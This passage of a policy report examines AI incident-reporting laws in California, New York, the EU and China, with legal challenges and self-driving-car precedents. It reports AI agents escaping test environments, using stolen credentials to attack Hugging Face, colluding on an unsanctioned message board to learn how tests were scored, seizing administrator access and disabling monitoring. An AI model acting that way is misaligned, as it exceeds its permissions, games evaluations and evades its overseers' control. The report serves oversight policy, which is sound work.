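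DWT does not mention a New York exemption from public records requests like California's. Without one, developers would rely on the state's general exemption for trade secrets and for commercial information whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. That exemption would probably protect a training method, but an embarrassing near miss might be harder to keep secret.

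### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies can therefore challenge a reporting law as compelled speech, and the outcome often depends on which of three tests the court applies.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unduly burdensome. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts use for other rules on commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further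 than necessary. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law compels noncommercial speech on a particular subject. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied strict scrutiny to a California reporting law, AB 587. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to explain their policies on each kind and count the posts they had flagged. A trial judge had approved the reports under *Zauderer*, reasoning that they merely described policies the companies already had. The Ninth Circuit held instead that these parts of the reports were probably noncommercial speech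 and would probably fail strict scrutiny, so it ordered the trial judge to block them while the case continued.

The court suggested that California could instead ask companies whether they moderated certain categories "without having to define those categories in a public report". Law professor Eric Goldman objected in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) that the court had acknowledged its own alternatives might also be unconstitutional.

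The same appeals court was more favorable to disclosure in a climate reporting case. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough.

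But the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The risk reports required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expects further appeals.

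By this reasoning, a state can probably require a developer to report its training compute and test scores, because they resemble a company's direct emissions. A duty to report what outside firms do with a model would be more like a duty to report a supplier's emissions.

Assessments of catastrophic risk are harder to classify because they are partly predictions. California can argue that SB 53 only asks companies to summarize assessments already made under their own frameworks, and that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. But the trial judge in the X Corp. case made a similar point about existing policies, and the appeals court still ruled against the state. An American version of the EU's Model Report would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because a developer would have to explain why it considers a danger acceptable.

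### Trade secrets

Companies can also argue that a disclosure law takes their property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the leading case on how this rule applies to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Federal law allowed the agency to use some of the data when considering competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that the strength of Monsanto's claim depended on what the law had promised when it submitted each set of data:

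- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of confidentiality, so using or disclosing the data was not a taking.
- From then until the end of September 1978, companies could label data as trade secrets and the government guaranteed to protect them. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After that, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto could no longer reasonably expect more secrecy than the law offered.

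Even where there was a taking, Monsanto's remedy was compensation, and the trial court had been wrong to block the law.

SB 53's confidential filings most resemble those of the middle period, since the state has exempted them from public records requests and must restrict access to the internal-use summaries. If a later legislature decided to publish old summaries, developers could argue that it had broken a promise. They would have a weaker case if the law had provided from the start that summaries would become public after, say, two years.

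Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily in return for permission to sell pesticides, but California gives AI developers no license in exchange for their reports. The developers could therefore argue that they had no real choice. The state could reply that they chose to do business in California, but a court might not accept that as an equivalent bargain.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has raised both objections against AB 2013, the California law on training data. Developers must post a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would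 give competitors a roadmap to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, published extracts from the order in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help consumers choose between models. For instance, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising.

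California won narrowly. Bernal found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim but had not shown that it was likely to. Further evidence might show that such general summaries do little to help consumers, or that the law demands more than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

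xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of November 28. The law remains in force in the meantime, and the trial court has paused its own proceedings. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

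xAI's trade-secret argument would be more convincing if the summaries contained more detail. Its own, like OpenAI's, mostly names broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties, according to Popular AI. The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California answers that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. But vague summaries also weaken the state's case, because the less they contain, the harder it is to show that they help consumers.

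### Whether these cases affect confidential filings

The xAI ruling will matter most for public documents such as SB 53's transparency reports. It applies less directly to confidential filings, which consumers never see. A state would have to defend those on public safety grounds, and SB 53's finding that officials need timely reports to respond to dangerous capabilities is a good basis for that defense. A confidential filing also burdens speech less, because the company does not have to address the public, and it preserves trade secrets as long as the agency protects them.

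Even a confidential reporting requirement can be unconstitutional. In 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. That case concerned freedom of association, which an AI company could rarely invoke over its test results. But it shows that a state must still explain why it needs information, even if it promises to keep it secret. States can probably require facts about a developer's own models, but would probably find it harder to defend a demand for its opinions.

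### When only the agency knows

Confidential filing creates the opposite danger, that officials learn of a serious risk and the public does not. Suppose a developer's quarterly summary disclosed that a model had repeatedly disabled its own monitoring during internal use. A few people at the Office of Emergency Services would know, but customers about to receive the model would not, and SB 53 does not require the office to warn them.

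The anonymized annual reports from California and New York will be of limited help. They cover critical safety incidents, so they could omit a risk that appeared only in a quarterly summary. Because there are so few large developers, officials may also have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying a company.

The public would learn more if agencies released filings after a delay. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An agency could similarly publish a filing once the developer had fixed the problem or withdrawn the model, with a final deadline so that a slow repair did not keep the filing secret indefinitely. The deadline would need an exception for weaknesses that newer models shared.

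The pesticide law in the Monsanto case has a rule for emergencies, when delay is no use. The 1978 version generally opened health and safety data to qualified requesters while keeping manufacturing processes secret, but the head of the agency could disclose a process if necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. An AI law could likewise keep training methods confidential but let officials publish whatever people needed to protect themselves. Legislators would be wise to include this exception before companies start filing, because under the Monsanto ruling the state might have to compensate companies if it later broke a promise of secrecy.

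## How regulators read, check and act on filings

Large developers in California submit their confidential filings through a secure web portal at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the portal accepts summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models and reports of critical safety incidents. The public can also report incidents there.

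An incident report under SB 53 can be short. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, describes it in plain language and states whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

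### Reading a filing

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. SB 53 has no similar provision for the quarterly summaries, so the office could legally file them without reading them.

The office first has to decide which reports are urgent. Singer and colleagues, one of whom, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, also expect this choice to have lasting effects. The obvious first question is whether the danger is continuing, for example because an escaped agent still has the passwords to someone else's servers. Officials would also want to know whether other companies' models might have the same weakness. But SB 53's provision on sharing reports lists only government bodies as recipients, so it is unclear how much Cal OES could tell a developer's competitors.

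The quarterly summaries are most useful when an analyst compares them with each other and with the developer's framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to apply stricter controls once an internal model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. Its first summary gives a score of 35 percent and its second gives 44 percent. The third describes the results as "consistent with earlier assessments" and gives no number. The third summary would not look alarming by itself, but an analyst who had read the first two would ask whether the model had passed 50 percent and whether the new controls were in place. Analysts can't make this comparison if the developer changes its test every quarter, which SB 53 allows.

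An analyst who asks such a question may not get an answer, because SB 53 does not expressly authorize Cal OES to demand more documents or examine a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods, 2025), so Cal OES may have to refer a suspicious filing to the attorney general for investigation. The Department of Technology's only role is to recommend changes to the law's definitions.

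### Staff, budgets and powers

In early 2026 the governor proposed giving Cal OES two positions and $618,000 a year to set up the two reporting channels under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For comparison, the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for rescuing pets during evacuations.

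The attorney general's department would have received eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. Committee staff recommended in March that legislators leave both requests open. Even with the proposed staff and funding, most of the state's capacity would be in enforcement, which usually begins after something has gone wrong.

The number of filings should be manageable. Ten large developers reporting quarterly would send 40 summaries a year, less than one a week. Understanding them is harder, because they may cover biological weapons, hacking and models that deceive their developers, and few people know all three subjects well. The developers' risk assessments behind these summaries can also be long. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report on the forum LessWrong. An analyst would need to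 understand the full assessment to notice what a summary left out.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will have more authority. It could use its rulemaking power to specify what a useful summary must contain. Developers will also need its agreement to report on any schedule other than quarterly, DWT explains, while developers in California can set their own. Large developers will pay the office's operating costs in shares that the department assigns. The office can therefore hire specialists without competing for general tax revenue, although the companies will have a reason to resist a larger budget. New York has not published a staffing figure for the office.

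The EU AI Office has the broadest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to the model through its programming interface or source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a suspected systemic risk. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many work on other subjects, such as research funding and the use of AI by European businesses.

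| Agency | Staff and money | Main powers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 positions and $618,000 a year (proposed) | Reviews incident reports and passes them to other government bodies | None under SB 53 |
| California attorney general | 8 positions and $2.2 million in the first year (proposed) | Investigates and sues | $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Paid for by large developers | Writes rules, monitors compliance and receives reports | $1,000 a day for disclosure statements; courts can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations |
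| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Requests documents, evaluates models and can seek a recall through the Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the same total. A recall may matter more to a developer, because it threatens future sales as well as past profits.

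### What agencies have done with filings so far

Very little is public about how these agencies have used filings. California has not released a count of the incident reports or quarterly summaries it received in 2026, and New York will not begin collecting them until January. The EU's Model Reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office has challenged a developer's reasoning or made it change a model.

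California's first official account of critical safety incidents is due in January 2027, when Cal OES must begin sending an anonymized annual report to the legislature and governor. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

These reports could understate how many incidents occurred in a year. The Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If none of these caused an injury or otherwise met the statutory definition, Cal OES could report very few or no critical safety incidents. Legislators would learn more if the office also explained which kinds of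 events developers had judged to be outside the definition, but the office may not know.

New York's first annual report is due in January 2028. It must cover incidents, and it can also include recommended changes to the law and any other information the department considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Officials could therefore use it to describe a trend that appeared only in the quarterly summaries.

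### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

California had no filing to start from when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. Its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

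METR published more detail in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Unlike Hugging Face, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not what the answers were. This matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers would not stop agents looking for the scoring method.

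SB 53 reportedly did not require an incident report, so the California attorney general had to gather evidence by subpoena. The attorney general's office says OpenAI gave it little. The office's complaint describes the response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that OpenAI had sent to outsiders. The office learned that there were more than 80 losses of control during testing, but did not learn the details of every one.

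The complaint also describes events that would interest a safety regulator even if they harmed no outsider. In one, OpenAI's experimental agents allegedly attacked the company's infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. In others, agents allegedly attacked code databases and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

California's lawsuit relies on older laws that apply to any business. The state argues under the unfair competition law that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising careful monitoring and secure test environments while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also argues under public nuisance law that this conduct endangers the public. Boone reports that the attorney general wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

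Neither claim requires the state to show that a model caused a death or injury, so these laws can cover cases that SB 53 misses. But enforcing them is slow. The state sued almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, and it still has to prove that the company's assurances were misleading or its conduct a nuisance. If SB 53 had required reports of these escapes, officials could have started with the date and a description of each one, and failing to report one would have been a violation.

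OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. The company's openness about the attack counts somewhat in its favor, since the law apparently allowed it to stay silent. However, a company that discloses voluntarily can choose which incidents to describe.

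### OpenAI's proposed amendments

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, becoming the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, The Next Web reports. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

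This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the alleged attack on OpenAI's own systems, because that attack did not involve a third party's security. A regulator would still have good reason to want a report of such an attack, because an agent that gains control of its developer's computers might be able to switch off its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. The definition would also miss a model that escaped onto the internet but had not tried to break into anything before staff caught it.

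OpenAI calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. The company did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, and Nathan Calvin of Encode found its later claims of support "a little funny". But Calvin welcomed its proposal to extend the incident rules, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI made the request in the final days of the legislative session, and the extension is still a proposal in the bills for 2027.

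### Four ways to check a report

An agency can check a developer's report by demanding the documents behind it, hiring an auditor, listening to employees or placing an evaluator inside the company, and each method tends to catch different errors.

The simplest way for regulators to start checking a filing is to request the documents behind it. If a summary states that a model failed a biological weapons test, an official can ask for the test plan, the raw results and staff emails about them. The raw results might show that the testers stopped early or left out the model's best attempts. But the official has to know enough to ask for the right material, and the documents will not reveal a test that the company never considered.

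Audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, are more systematic. An auditor can select promises in the company's framework and look for evidence that staff kept them. If the company promised to run a test before every major release, for example, the auditor can list the releases and check the date of each test. A company that promises very little could still pass the audit while using a dangerous model.

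The size of the sample also matters. Suppose a developer has 40 test reports and four contain serious errors. An auditor who checks five at random has a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 15 raises the chance to 86 percent. An agency reading the auditor's conclusion would therefore need to know how many reports the auditor checked and whether the company helped choose them.

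Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will work with them again, according to a CalMatters article that Lost Coast Outpost republished in 2026 under the title *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*. Under this pressure, even an honest auditor might phrase a criticism more gently, or accept a company's explanation when it could have asked for another test.

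California has started building a system to supervise AI auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a framework for independent verification organizations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, from the same session, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

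Employees can reveal what a document request or audit would miss, such as a manager's instruction not to write down a result. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation. They can also report directly to the attorney general. But an engineer who doesn't work on safety may have less protection, and an employee who sees only one part of a project can misunderstand it.

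An embedded evaluator works inside the company long enough to follow a model as it changes, which makes it harder for staff to prepare a clean set of records just before an inspection. The evaluator can watch tests as they happen, talk to the people running them and notice when a team starts using a new model. But an evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff may come to see risks as they do, so rotating evaluators regularly would help. The evaluator also needs permission to report bad news to the state, since inside access is of limited use if the company can decide what gets reported.

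### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what such access can add. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report also covered two other dangers, automated AI research and help with chemical or biological weapons.

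METR's best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It thought safeguards and alignment training contributed less. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

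METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public report would have seen the same conclusion of low risk and might have trusted the safeguards too much.

If a model is safe because its safeguards work well, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too. But a safety argument that relies on the model lacking some ability can fail as soon as the next model gains it. An agency that had read METR's review would therefore want new evidence with each major improvement, even if the previous report had rated the risk as low.

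METR (2026) had published a similar review in May of the argument about automated AI research in an earlier Anthropic report. It issued an original and an updated review, with an appendix on how the two differed, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the updated review anticipated. This suggests that an outside reader can improve a report as well as grade it. However, Anthropic cooperated with both reviews, so they provide little evidence of how much an evaluator could learn at a company that wanted to hide a problem.

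### What California's November report recommends

On November 18, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which sets out how the state could strengthen its AI laws. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom had convened the experts by executive order in September, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents.

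The report proposes that California move away from relying on each company's own framework. The state would set baseline safety standards, so a developer could no longer comply with the law just by keeping weak promises in its own framework. Independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

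Several recommendations address the weaknesses in auditing. California would license auditors and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who often speak more freely once they have left a company.

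The report also recommends a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and a duty to disclose how much computing power goes to automating AI development. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

### AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, less than three weeks after the report. The bill would turn many of the recommendations into law. California's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, and Mowshowitz reports that the attorney general sponsors bills only a few times a year.

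| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 report | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | No separate deadline in published summaries | 1 hour |
| Risk assessment before internal use | As the developer's framework provides | Independent testing at every stage | Required |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Mandatory, possibly assigned by the state | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
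| Emergency powers | None | Shutdown orders | Emergency orders from Cal OES |
| Test for a large developer | $500 million in revenue | No figure in published summaries | $100 million a year in frontier AI research spending |

The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the kind of loss of control that occurred in the summer of 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is "unclear" whether any of those incidents was reportable under current law, which is more cautious than some press reports. A clearer definition would help honest developers as well as the state, because a company that is unsure whether to report now has to weigh a possible penalty for not reporting against the bad publicity of reporting.

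AB 1 would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. A company could then hardly justify skipping a quarterly summary by saying it had not assessed a new model. State-assigned evaluators could check whether the assessment was serious, and the developer would have less influence over the choice of evaluator.

Cal OES could issue an emergency order to contain an incident or disclose information about it. This would partly solve the problem of officials knowing about a danger that customers do not, but officials would have to decide quickly with incomplete evidence. If a company reported at two in the morning that AI agents had escaped, officials would need to know which computers to disconnect and whether doing so would disrupt a hospital or a bank.

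The agency would need far more than two specialists. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control in a year, as many as OpenAI has admitted to over an unspecified period, Cal OES would receive about eight reports a week. Most might be minor, but someone would have to read them all to identify any serious ones. AB 1 includes a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could supply some of the expertise if legislators fund it. The short deadlines will help only if companies can file a brief first report and add details later, because they may not understand an incident after one hour or even 24.

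### Filing as a condition of release in China

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, a company needs the regulator's clearance before it can launch such a service, so an incomplete filing can delay its product. American states lack this power to hold back a launch.

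The filing includes evidence from tests. Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 percent must be acceptable. Companies also test whether the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) reports that officials also question the models directly, in a process that can take months.

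These tests are more concrete than anything in SB 53, but they mostly address other risks. The standard covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations, privacy and accuracy. A chatbot could do well on every test and still be able to break into computer networks. The government's power to delay a release also lets it suppress political speech, so a direct copy would be unacceptable, and probably unconstitutional, in the United States.

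China's public algorithm registry began under earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The rules took effect in March 2022, and the regulator published the first 30 entries that August, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Sheehan and Du explain that companies give the government a security self-assessment and information about training data, while the public sees only a short version. A typical public entry describes the algorithm's purpose and, in general terms, how it works.

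The regulator also publishes lists of generative AI services that have completed the newer process, and counted 302 by the end of 2024. Outsiders can use these lists to check that a service has filed, but the lists don't show how it scored or what changes officials required. The 2023 rules also don't cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer whose agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, would not have had to describe the model in one of these filings beforehand.

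## Whether mandatory disclosure changed behaviour in other industries

Between 2014 and 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how often people had to take over from the software. These reports are the closest precedent for the state's rules on frontier AI, because a young industry was describing its own tests of an unfinished technology to a state agency. Older disclosure rules, on subjects from drinking water to heart surgery, offer better evidence on whether reporting changes what organizations do. Most of that evidence concerns information the public could see, so it applies less to confidential filings.

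### What self-driving car companies reported

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called it a disengagement when the software switched off after detecting a failure or the safety driver had to take control to keep the car safe. The DMV's reporting form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), asked for each car's number of disengagements and its test miles month by month.

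The DMV published the results, and journalists divided miles by disengagements to rank the companies. The cars were improving fast by this measure. Waymo (2019), the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, announced that its disengagement rate had halved in 2018. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) and Claims Journal (2020) reported figures for its competitors.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
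|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Zoox | About 1,700 | About 1,700 |
| Apple | 1.1 | 118 |

Much of Waymo's 10,000-fold lead over Apple in the table's 2018 reliability figures came from what Apple chose to count. In July 2018 Apple began separating out "important" disengagements. It had 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The narrower definition alone improved Apple's figure about 1,800-fold.

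Other companies also used their own judgment about which takeovers to report. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and left out cases where nothing bad would have happened, according to *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers did not report takeovers they considered unnecessary. These choices are defensible, since a safety driver should feel free to take over at the slightest doubt, but they made a company that counted every takeover look worse than one that filtered them.

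The companies also drove in different places. Cruise did all its California testing on the crowded streets of San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs and on freeways. Tesla reported a single 12-mile journey in 2019, with no disengagements.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the disengagement figures as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why accurate data can still mislead when used to compare companies. An analyst comparing two systems needs to know whether both companies counted the same kind of event, how many chances each system had to fail, and whether the systems operated in similar conditions. The disengagement reports gave total miles, which address the second question, but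 did not settle the first or third.

A fairer comparison is possible but takes much more work. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with estimates for human drivers. That study depended on Waymo's mileage data and its help. Because serious crashes are rare, proving a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles.

Incident counts from AI developers will have the same weakness. If one company reports 80 losses of control and another reports five, the first may be more careless, or it may have run 16 times as many tests or looked harder for incidents. Regulators would need the number of test runs and a common definition of losing control before they could tell which explanation was right.

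### Whether the reports changed how companies tested

These reports cannot show whether the duty to file made the cars safer. Every company testing on California's roads had to file, so there was no comparison group, and the technology was improving anyway.

The reports also seem to have affected behavior in less helpful ways. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagements creates an "odd incentive", because safety drivers may feel pressure not to take over. The reporting rule could therefore have made testing more dangerous. According to the same article, Arizona and Florida became centers for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements. AI developers could similarly discourage staff from recording near misses or move risky experiments to a place where the law does not apply.

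Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving cars, thought some of the companies' objections were valid but others "disingenuous", because the rules already required them to explain what had caused each disengagement and their explanations were inadequate. Better descriptions would have helped the DMV even if the totals remained impossible to compare.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

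Cruise's representatives met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and they did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video, and received it on October 13.

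On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several reasons, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Lawyers who later reviewed the episode for Cruise criticized the company's assumption that a video could give regulators all the information they needed.

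The annual reports played no part in the discovery because they did not cover cars in commercial service, and a yearly total would have arrived too late anyway. The DMV found out because it had a second source, and it could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

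California's AI agencies have no comparable power. A developer that withheld similar information from a filing under SB 53 could be sued and fined, but its model could stay on the market.

A power to suspend permits can also be too blunt. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency vehicles and collided with a fire truck, the DMV had few legal options besides suspending or revoking the company's permit. It persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

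### What California collects now

The DMV replaced disengagement reports in April 2026. In California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it agreed with companies that the old rule risked burdening them with reports of routine events that had nothing to do with safety. They must now report total miles, crashes and three kinds of event:

- system failures that require a test driver to take over;
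- driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to move them;
- hard braking during tests.

A car brakes hard if, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, it slows by at least 3 meters per second, with a deceleration of more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Two companies with the same sensor data should therefore count the same events. Identifying a system failure takes more judgment, because a company has to decide whether a malfunction kept the software from driving reliably.

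A precise measure can also distort behavior. A company could reduce its count of hard-braking events by programming its cars to brake more gently, which would be dangerous when a child runs into the road. But the DMV can check for this because it also collects crash reports.

Most of the new requirements also apply to commercial services. This closes a large gap. The California State Assembly says the DMV previously learned about stranded cars from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and the DMV can demand more information about an incident. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists milder sanctions the department can now impose, such as limits on a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation.

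Legislators could borrow much of this for AI. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent connected to a computer outside its test environment without permission. A developer could check its logs to see whether that had happened, and nobody would have to decide whether it amounted to a critical safety incident.

### Drinking water

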